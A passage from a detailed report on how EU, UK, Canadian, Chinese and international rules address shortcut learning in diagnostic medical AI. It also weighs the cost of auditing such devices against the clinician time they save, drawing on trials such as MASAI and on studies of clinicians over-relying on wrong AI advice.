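This rule could discourage repairs. Suppose a manufacturer learns in 2029 that its device relies on chest drains. If retraining the model counts as a significant change, the repaired version must meet every high-risk duty, while the faulty version could remain exempt. The Medical Device Regulation would still require the manufacturer to correct a dangerous device, but the manufacturer might choose to add a warning to the label instead of retraining the model.

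A hospital that substantially modifies a device can become legally responsible for it as the new provider. From 2028, the original manufacturer will generally have to give a new provider technical documents, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This would help a hospital whose engineers want to remove a spurious cue.

The European Parliament and Council also widened the right to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health records, to detect and correct bias. Developers of high-risk systems already had this right, and hospitals that use such systems now have it too. It creates no duty for hospitals to carry out the checks, and it comes with strict conditions:

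- The hospital or developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- Nobody else may receive or access the sensitive data.
- The hospital or developer must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.

The second condition could make it difficult to share the data with an independent auditor, who may have to write the tests and let the hospital run them. Because of the third, a hospital should save the results for each subgroup before it deletes the patients' records, so that it can compare those results with the next audit's. These conditions apply only to data used under this provision. A hospital may have other legal grounds for auditing with its own clinical records.

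### The United Kingdom

The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024 took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The regulations require manufacturers to keep a surveillance plan, collect data on their devices in use, report serious incidents within deadlines of 15 days or less, and look for trends. These duties closely resemble the EU's, and a manufacturer can likewise meet them without detecting a stable shortcut.

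The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has used its AI Airlock, in which developers test products with the agency's advice, to find out where existing rules fit AI poorly. According to the MHRA, the pilot showed that manufacturers need to keep monitoring devices on the market for over-reliance by users and changes in performance.

A second phase, with seven more technologies, ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) concludes that controlled tests may not reproduce a device's performance in real use. Manufacturers should therefore design premarket tests around the conditions in which hospitals will use the device, and follow them with robust monitoring.

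MHRA's *AI Airlock AI In Vitro Diagnostics Simulation Report* describes a workshop on how differences in the preparation and digitisation of tissue slides affect diagnostic AI. These differences are a likely source of spurious cues. If one laboratory supplies most of the cancer slides and its scanner produces slightly darker images, a model can learn to detect the darkness instead of the cancer. An auditor can test for this by scanning the same slides on two machines. Because the tissue is identical, any consistent difference in the scores must come from the digitisation.

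The Airlock's findings are better evidence about gaps in regulation than about the safety of particular devices. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the regulator helped shape the questions and advised on test methods, but the developers carried out all the tests and analyses. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* states that it is not formal guidance.

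The findings feed into the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the government set up in September 2025 to advise the MHRA on a new framework. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People dissatisfied with the rules are more likely to respond, so the figure probably overstates dissatisfaction.

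The charity Patient Safety Learning summarises the Commission's ten findings, published in June 2026. Respondents to the consultation wanted stronger clinical evidence, better postmarket surveillance and rules that cover a device's whole life. The findings impose no duties.

### NICE and prostate imaging

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which technologies to use but doesn't decide whether a device may be sold. In 2026 it began to assess AI that helps clinicians read MRI scans of the prostate. NICE's provisional schedule set consultation on the draft guidance for 11 August to 1 September and publication for 12 November.

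NICE's *Equality and health inequality impact assessment* (2026) covers one of the conditions that make shortcuts more likely. It says that results may not generalise if developers built and validated the software on data that underrepresented some groups of patients. A shortcut audit would also need to consider cues from earlier care. For example, a biopsy can leave bleeding that shows up on a later MRI scan. If most of the cancers in a training set came from men who had already had a biopsy, a model could learn to recognise the bleeding.

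Undiagnosed cases can distort the measured sensitivity here too. According to NICE's *Final scope* (2026), a single radiologist reads most scans and scores the suspicion of cancer, usually from 1 to 5. Patients who score 3 or more should be offered further investigation. If a device's output leads the radiologist to lower a score from 3 to 2, the patient may never have a biopsy. An evaluator would therefore need biopsies or long follow-up for at least some patients with low scores.

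### Canada

Health Canada's *Pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025) applies to devices in classes II to IV of Canada's four classes. It asks manufacturers to explain how their data represent the patients who will use the device in Canada, including differences in sex and skin colour, and to report performance in relevant subgroups. The risk analysis should consider bias, overfitting (learning details of the training data that don't hold elsewhere) and loss of performance over time. Manufacturers should also describe how they will monitor the device after it goes on sale, and they can submit a predetermined change control plan.

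Health Canada's guidance is not law, but the agency can refuse a licence if the evidence is inadequate. The guidance emphasises patient characteristics, which would help to find a shortcut based on sex or skin colour. A manufacturer could follow it closely and still miss shortcuts based on drains or scanners unless it treated these as relevant subgroups. After a device is sold, the law helps by requiring Canadian hospitals to report serious incidents involving it to Health Canada within 30 days.

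### China

China's National Medical Products Administration describes the tests in more detail. In its 2019 review points for deep-learning software that supports clinical decisions, the agency asks applicants to identify the main factors that affect performance, such as the imaging equipment, its settings and the mix of diseases. It also says that clinical trial sites should differ from the main sources of training data. A broader guideline from 2022 adds stress tests, which use rare or unusual real cases, and adversarial tests, which use inputs designed to make the model fail.

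The equipment analysis could reveal that a model relies on the scanner used, and a stress test on untreated collapsed lungs would expose a model that detects chest drains instead of the collapse itself. But the applicant chooses which unusual cases to include, so a cue that nobody suspects can still go undetected. The documents are guidance, and an applicant may use other methods if it justifies them.

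### International principles

In 2021 the American, Canadian and British regulators published ten principles of good machine-learning practice. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum adopted a revised set in January 2025. The principles are not binding, but they influence what reviewers in many countries ask for.

Under the 2021 version, developers should keep training and test data independent, taking into account patients, data acquisition and sites. A random split of one hospital's images would not meet that standard. Test plans should also consider important subgroups and "potential confounding factors", which cover most of the variables behind shortcuts.

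Another principle focuses on the combined performance of the clinician and the device. That is the right measure of benefit to patients, but a shortcut audit also needs results for the device alone.

### How the jurisdictions compare

Of the laws and guidance compared below, only the FDA's non-binding 2025 draft appears to mention spurious correlations explicitly. The others address the problem in terms of bias, confounding factors, representative data or the effects of equipment. The closest binding American rule, which covers software that takes measurements from images, refers to confounders.

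A hospital can benefit from the strictest rules a manufacturer has had to meet anywhere. For example, if a device is sold in both the United States and Britain, a British hospital can ask the manufacturer for the subgroup results it gave the FDA.

| | Subgroup testing | Representative data | Monitoring after sale | Publication of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Binding for some device types; recommended more widely in draft guidance | Binding for some device types, sometimes with test sites not used in development | Incident reports are binding; further studies for some devices | FDA publishes summaries, which vary in detail |
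| EU, Medical Device Regulation | No specific duty | Evidence must suit the intended purpose and patients | Binding plan, indicators and incident reports | Public summary for implants and class III devices only |
| EU, AI Act (from August 2028) | Binding search for harmful biases; group results for users where appropriate | Binding | Binding for manufacturers and hospitals | No general duty to publish test results for devices |
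| Great Britain | No specific duty | General safety and performance duties only | Binding plan and incident reports since June 2025 | No general duty; NICE publishes its own evidence reviews |
| Canada | Guidance | Guidance, with attention to Canadian patients | Incident reports are binding; performance monitoring is guidance | Decision summaries for some higher-risk devices |
| China | Guidance on equipment, settings and disease mix | Guidance, including trial sites outside the main training sources | Adverse event monitoring is binding | Review reports for some devices |
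| International principles | Recommended, including confounding factors | Recommended | Recommended | Recommend clear information for users |

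## Audit cost against the time the tool saves

None of these rules provides staff for an audit. Hospitals often buy diagnostic AI because they are short of radiologists, but an audit needs radiologists to label cues, confirm diagnoses and reread images. If a clinician carefully rechecks every output, the device may save no time. Whether a hospital gains depends on how much time the device saves on each case, how many cases it handles, and how many outputs staff recheck.

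### How much time the devices save

The best evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the double-reading group, a reduction of 44.2%. They also found more cancers with AI, 338 against 262.

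The saved readings did not lead to more missed cancers overall. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But all the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines, so the trial can't show whether the AI relies on something that images from other manufacturers' machines lack.

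AI also reduced the reading workload by 33.5% in a Danish screening programme, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026).

Hernström and colleagues counted readings but did not measure how long they took. Their figures imply 0.92 fewer readings per woman. If a reading takes one minute, a programme that screens 40,000 women a year would save about 610 hours annually.

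Savings are smaller when a radiologist still checks every case. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied a model that drafts X-ray reports for radiologists to correct. Across 11,980 X-rays, the average time per report was 159.8 seconds, compared with 189.2 seconds for the same radiologists before they used the model. The difference of 29.4 seconds has a margin of error of 21.5. Other radiologists rated a sample of 800 reports and found no difference in accuracy. The study wasn't randomised, but radiologists who didn't use the model got no faster over the same period. (The researchers put the total saving at over 63 hours, although their averages imply about 98.)

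Other studies of drafted reports found different gains. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* (2026), an experienced neuroradiologist's total time for 30 cases fell from 42.9 to 27.9 minutes, saving about half a minute per case. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (2026), one of three radiologists wrote reports 27% faster with AI, but another took 9% longer, and the overall gain was not statistically significant. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026), drafts improved junior radiologists' reports, but a senior radiologist still reviewed every one.

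Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, reviewed 21 studies and found that AI saved time mainly on normal examinations. In one study of 18,680 chest X-rays, the average reading time fell from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds, but the average for X-rays with abnormal findings stayed at about 18.5 seconds. A hospital with sicker patients would therefore save less time. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on breast imaging, cites a study in which AI made readers more accurate but no faster.

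The table converts these results into hours a year for a hospital with 40,000 cases.

| Source | Task | Without AI | With AI | Hours saved a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Drafted X-ray reports | 189.2 s | 159.8 s | 327 |
| A study reviewed by Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues | Drafted reports | 34.2 s | 19.8 s | 160 |
| *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* | Drafted chest X-ray reports | 114.3 s | 105.4 s | 99, not statistically significant |
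| Another study reviewed by Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues | Reading chest X-rays | 14.8 s | 13.3 s | 17 |
| *ESR Essentials* | Reading mammograms | 146 s | 149 s | None |

The largest savings probably come from removing a human reading altogether, as in Sweden, which is also where a shortcut is most dangerous.

The same is true of software that filters alerts. Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow*, studied small implants that record the heart's rhythm and send alerts to a clinic. Many alerts are false or repeat what staff already know. From the records of 19,320 patients at 140 US clinics, the researchers estimated that a clinic with 600 patients would receive 5,078 such alerts a year from ordinary monitors and 2,110 from Medtronic monitors whose AI removes false alerts. At 11.3 minutes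 of staff time per alert, the difference is 559 hours a year, or between 400 and 1,092 hours depending on which manufacturer's ordinary monitors are used for comparison.

These hours are projections, since the researchers took the 11.3 minutes from an earlier study and didn't time the clinics' staff. Two of the researchers work for Medtronic. The fairest comparison is probably with Medtronic's other monitors, which gives 412 hours.

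The study also didn't measure how many true alerts the AI removed in these clinics. In earlier tests, the AI kept 99.2% of true alerts for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and all true alerts for pauses. If a clinic could retrieve the removed alerts, rechecking a random 5% of them would take about 28 hours a year, a small part of the time the AI saves.

### What auditing and monitoring cost

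Few hospitals have published how many hours an audit took. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) recorded the hours they spent auditing two models that predict which patients will die within a year, so that doctors can discuss end-of-life care early enough. In three departments at Stanford, they compared the predictions with doctors' own expectations and broke down the results by age, sex and race.

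The audit took an average of 115 person-hours per department, spread over 8 to 10 months. Data analysis took 48 hours and calculating the sample size took 15. The clinicians spent only about 7 hours assessing patients. In the two departments where the team had to ask many clinicians for help, sending the requests and organising a reward of chocolates each took about 24 hours. The researchers estimate that repeating the audit would take about 75 hours because they could reuse their code and presentations.

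An audit for shortcuts would probably take longer than the one by Lu and colleagues, who didn't label cues, edit inputs or search training data. They also avoided waiting for outcomes by asking doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died within one or two years. Many of their subgroups still had fewer than ten patients, too few for a conclusion. Having two specialists describe altered images, as in the dermatology audit, would add about five hours of each specialist's time per classifier.

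Monitoring can cost more than the audit itself. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes how UW Health in Wisconsin introduced software that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. Professional coders checked whether the notes supported the diagnosis codes that hospitals need for billing, and found that accuracy had fallen from 79% to 35%. The cause was a change to the note template rather than the AI. Staff had simplified the template when the hospital introduced the software, and had left out an automatic list of diagnoses. Accuracy returned to 80% after they restored the list and retrained the doctors.

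Monitoring that takes less work would probably have missed the problem. The hospital also tracked how often doctors used the software, how long they spent on notes and how much they worked after hours. None of these measures changed by a statistically significant amount when the new template arrived.

But the coders spent 598 hours on their checks. The software saved each doctor about 0.35 hours a day on notes, so the 20 doctors in this phase would have needed about 85 full days in clinic to save as many hours. The phase lasted only 15 weeks, or about 75 working days, so the checks probably took more time than the software saved, although a coder's hour costs less than a doctor's. Afshar and colleagues judged manual checking unsustainable for a larger group.

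*Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) covers 12 cases of hospitals using AI for work such as writing notes and scheduling, including one at UW Health. Wang and Wang found much better evidence that these systems create work than of how much that work costs. At another US health system, for example, researchers counted 1,804 edits to AI drafts from 200 consultations but didn't measure how long the edits took. Wang and Wang also cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of medical AI, of which only 28% reported implementation costs and 57% reported operating costs.

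AI doesn't always create extra work. In a German eye department, senior doctors continued to review notes after the hospital introduced AI, and a controlled study found no significant increase in revisions. None of the 12 systems was a diagnostic device, so they are only a rough guide to how much work auditing one would take.

### Working out the break-even point

A hospital can estimate whether a device saves time after the audit with this formula:

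Net hours = N(s − fr)/60 − F

N is the number of cases a year, and s is the number of minutes the device saves on each. A fraction f of the cases get a recheck, which is a separate reading by someone who hasn't seen the device's output and takes r minutes. F is the number of hours a year the hospital spends on auditing and monitoring regardless of the number of cases. The time a radiologist spends correcting a draft doesn't count as a recheck, because studies such as Huang and colleagues' have already subtracted it from the saving.

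Suppose a hospital has 40,000 cases a year and the device saves 1.5 minutes on each, or 1,000 hours in total before subtracting rechecks and F. Each recheck takes 4 minutes, and F is 400 hours. An audit as long as Stanford's would take 115 of those 400 hours, leaving about five and a half hours a week for labelling cues, monitoring and investigating alarms. The table compares this hospital with a smaller one that has the same F and recheck time but only 10,000 cases.

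| Share of cases rechecked | Net hours, 40,000 cases | Net hours, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | −150 |
| 5% | 467 | −183 |
| 22.5% | 0 | −300 |
| 100% | −2,067 | −817 |

Setting the net hours to zero gives the largest share that the hospital can recheck without losing time:

f = (s − 60F/N)/r

The larger hospital can recheck up to (1.5 − 0.6)/4, or 22.5%, of its cases before the audit takes more time than the device saves. This limit rises with the number of cases but can't exceed 37.5%, its value with no fixed audit time. The smaller hospital loses time even without rechecks, because the device saves it only 250 hours and the audit takes 400. With these figures, a hospital needs at least 16,000 cases a year to break even without rechecks, and about 18,500 if it rechecks 5%.

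The assumed saving of 1.5 minutes is generous, at three times the 29.4 seconds that Huang and colleagues measured. With their figure, the larger hospital would save 327 hours but lose 73 overall after the audit, even without rechecks. It would need about 49,000 cases to break even. If its yearly audit took only 75 hours, as a repeat of the Stanford audit would, the hospital could recheck about 9% of cases before losing time. But an audit that short is unlikely to include the tests that expose a shortcut.

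The formula also gives everyone's hours equal value. Suppose data analysts do 300 of the 400 fixed hours, and an analyst's hour costs a third as much as a radiologist's. The audit then costs the equivalent of 200 radiologist hours, which leaves the smaller hospital with a net saving of 50 hours before rechecks. A hospital that is short of radiologists but has analysts available may reasonably accept a loss in total hours.

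Saved time doesn't always save money either. Wang and Wang point out that it affects the budget only if the hospital can reduce overtime or staffing, treat more patients, or use the time for something else. A radiologist who saves 30 seconds on each X-ray may simply finish the list a little earlier. Before buying a device, the hospital should decide what it will do with the time, then check after a year whether it has done so.

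### The cost of missed disease

The formula leaves out harm to patients. Suppose the larger hospital has 800 patients a year with a collapsed lung, and a shortcut causes staff to miss eight they would otherwise have found. The hospital still saves 467 hours after auditing and rechecking 5% of cases, but that is about 58 hours for each patient missed, a trade few hospitals would knowingly make.

An auditor can add the harm to the calculation:

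Net value = N(s − fr)/60 − F − Mh

Here M is the number of extra missed cases a year, and h is the number of staff hours the hospital would give up to prevent one. In the example, auditing and rechecking take 533 hours. If h is 100, they are worthwhile when they prevent at least six missed cases. For a condition that can kill within hours, most people would choose a much larger h, and preventing a single missed case could then justify the audit.

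M can also be negative. In the MASAI trial, the AI group had 76 more detected cancers, a benefit that a count of hours would leave out. Some of those cancers might never have harmed the women, so the hospital would need to consider the value of finding them as well as how many were found.

A hospital doesn't know M until somebody has measured the device's errors. If it skips the audit, the calculation looks better only because M is missing. A manager who presents a device's time savings should therefore also state how many errors the hospital looked for and in which patients.

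### Whether a clinician's review can replace an audit

Some hospitals rely on clinicians to catch the device's errors, since a clinician makes the final decision. Clinicians do reject many outputs. In the MASAI trial, the AI marked 1.2% of mammograms as extra-high risk. Radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled only 38.9%.

Other experiments show that wrong advice can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave radiologists AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong for some images.

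| Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares wrong advice with correct advice rather than no advice, so part of the difference may come from correct suggestions helping readers. The experiment also can't show how often such errors happen in ordinary work. It is still strong evidence that experience doesn't fully protect a reader from a wrong suggestion.

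Scepticism doesn't fully protect readers either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after being told the system was unreliable. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a small study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted them less than the correct ones.

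A reader can also interpret an image correctly and then act on the device's mistake. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee doctors assessed breast images alongside wrong AI risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A hospital that checks only whether the written finding is correct would miss these errors.

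Some groups rely on AI less heavily. *Clinicians’ Trust* cites a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgment and gave more weight to correct advice than to incorrect advice. They were specialists doing a familiar task. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that over-reliance is more common among trainees and non-specialists and increases when an output is harder to verify. It adds that showing the AI's reasons doesn't consistently help and can increase trust in wrong advice.

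Shortcuts are a particular problem for a clinician's review because they often produce false reassurance. Radiologists in the MASAI trial could see the AI's risk score before reading a mammogram. Hernström and colleagues intended this to reduce false alarms by making radiologists less likely to recall women with low scores. The approach worked well overall, but if a shortcut gave a woman with cancer a low score, seeing that score would make the only radiologist reading her mammogram less suspicious.

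Suppose radiologists working alone would find 16 of the 20 untreated collapsed lungs that the drain detector misses. If a "clear" result from the device led them to find only 9, they would miss 11 patients instead of 4. Each radiologist might see only one or two of these patients in a year, too few to notice the pattern.

A more careful review of every case would catch more errors, but the larger hospital in the example could spend only 54 seconds per case on it before losing time (1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 minutes). A clinician's review is still worthwhile, especially during an audit, but it can't provide full protection and preserve the full time saving.

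### Ways to make auditing cheaper

Rechecking can take less time if the hospital concentrates on the cases where errors are most likely. In the earlier example, the hospital suspected an older scanner, which took 10% of the images. Rechecking 5% of all cases takes 133 hours and covers about 200 images from that scanner. Rechecking 20% of that scanner's images and 1% of the rest takes 77 hours and covers 800 of its images.

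The hospital should recheck some cases at random, rather than choosing them all by the device's own score. If it rechecked all 125 patients flagged by the drain detector, it would find none of the 20 missed collapsed lungs, because the detector cleared all 20 of those patients. Rechecking a random 125 of the 875 cleared patients would find about three. The Swedish programme's second readings similarly cover mainly the women who got the AI's highest score. To check for false reassurance, a second radiologist could also read a random 5% of the mammograms with lower scores. In the trial, this would have added about 2,400 readings, or 5% of the number the AI saved.

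Sharing an audit helps small hospitals most. Suppose 300 of the 400 fixed hours go to work that is the same everywhere, such as writing the tests and analysis code, and ten hospitals with 10,000 cases each divide that work equally. Each hospital then spends 130 fixed hours instead of 400, including 100 that it must spend locally on cues found only there. With 5% of cases rechecked, each gains about 87 hours a year instead of losing 183.

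Wang and Wang suggest that a regional organisation could take on monitoring for several hospitals, but only if the hospitals settle how it is funded, what data it can access and who must act on a problem. They warn that sharing the monitoring can move the work to an organisation whose capacity nobody has measured.

Automated tools reduce the work of auditing, but their output also has to be checked. UW Health replaced its coders' manual review with a language model that extracted diagnosis codes from the notes of 30,468 consultations over three months. The model's overall compliance scores correlated closely with the coders' scores (0.97), but it missed about a third of the codes it should have found (a recall of 0.66). A tool like this could be useful for noticing a large change across the hospital, such as the fall from 79% to 35%, but unreliable for individual patients. If its misses were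 concentrated in one type of patient, it could also hide a problem in that subgroup, so a hospital should compare the tool with human reviewers within each subgroup before depending on it.

Automation also can't investigate the fault. Wang and Wang note that a dashboard can raise an alarm but can't provide the staff, the developer's cooperation or the authority to fix the problem. F should therefore include time for investigations, even when software does all the routine monitoring.

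### Who pays

The people who save time often don't do the extra work. At UW Health, doctors spent less time on notes while coders spent hundreds of hours checking them. In a radiology department, a tool may save radiologists time but add work for analysts and IT staff. Wang and Wang cite interviews with 21 experts who described a "responsibility vacuum", in which hospitals were unclear about who should do the monitoring, did it inconsistently and undervalued it. A hospital can avoid this by giving the audit its own budget and comparing the hours saved and added across all departments.

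The developer's invoice doesn't show the full cost. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a US health system that offered note-writing software to more than 2,400 clinicians with no apparent added cost per user. The health system needed a ten-person team to install the software, train users and solve problems. If each team member spent 1,800 hours a year on this work, the support took about 7.5 hours per clinician a year. Running a model on the hospital's own computers doesn't avoid such costs. In one case, it required servers costing more than $200,000 and staff with salaries above $100,000 a year.

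It makes sense for developers to pay for tests that don't depend on a particular hospital's patients. A developer can search the training data and test edited images once for each version of the device. If this takes 300 hours and 100 hospitals use the device, the work comes to three hours per hospital. The developer will probably include the cost in the price, but each hospital would still pay far less than if it repeated the work itself. An independent party would still have to hold the criteria and check the results.

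Natarajan and colleagues warn that a low price can hide the value of patient records that a hospital lets the developer use commercially. An audit can raise this issue because the developer may ask for local images to test the device. The contract can allow this use without giving the developer the right to train new products on the images.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend counting validation, monitoring and oversight as part of a device's cost, reviewing that cost regularly, and keeping the ability to switch to another product. A hospital with 10,000 cases a year could apply this advice before signing a contract by asking the developer and neighbouring hospitals how much of the 400 hours they will take on. If they will take on none, the device will take more staff time than it saves, and the hospital would need another reason to buy it, such as good evidence that it finds disease that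 radiologists miss.
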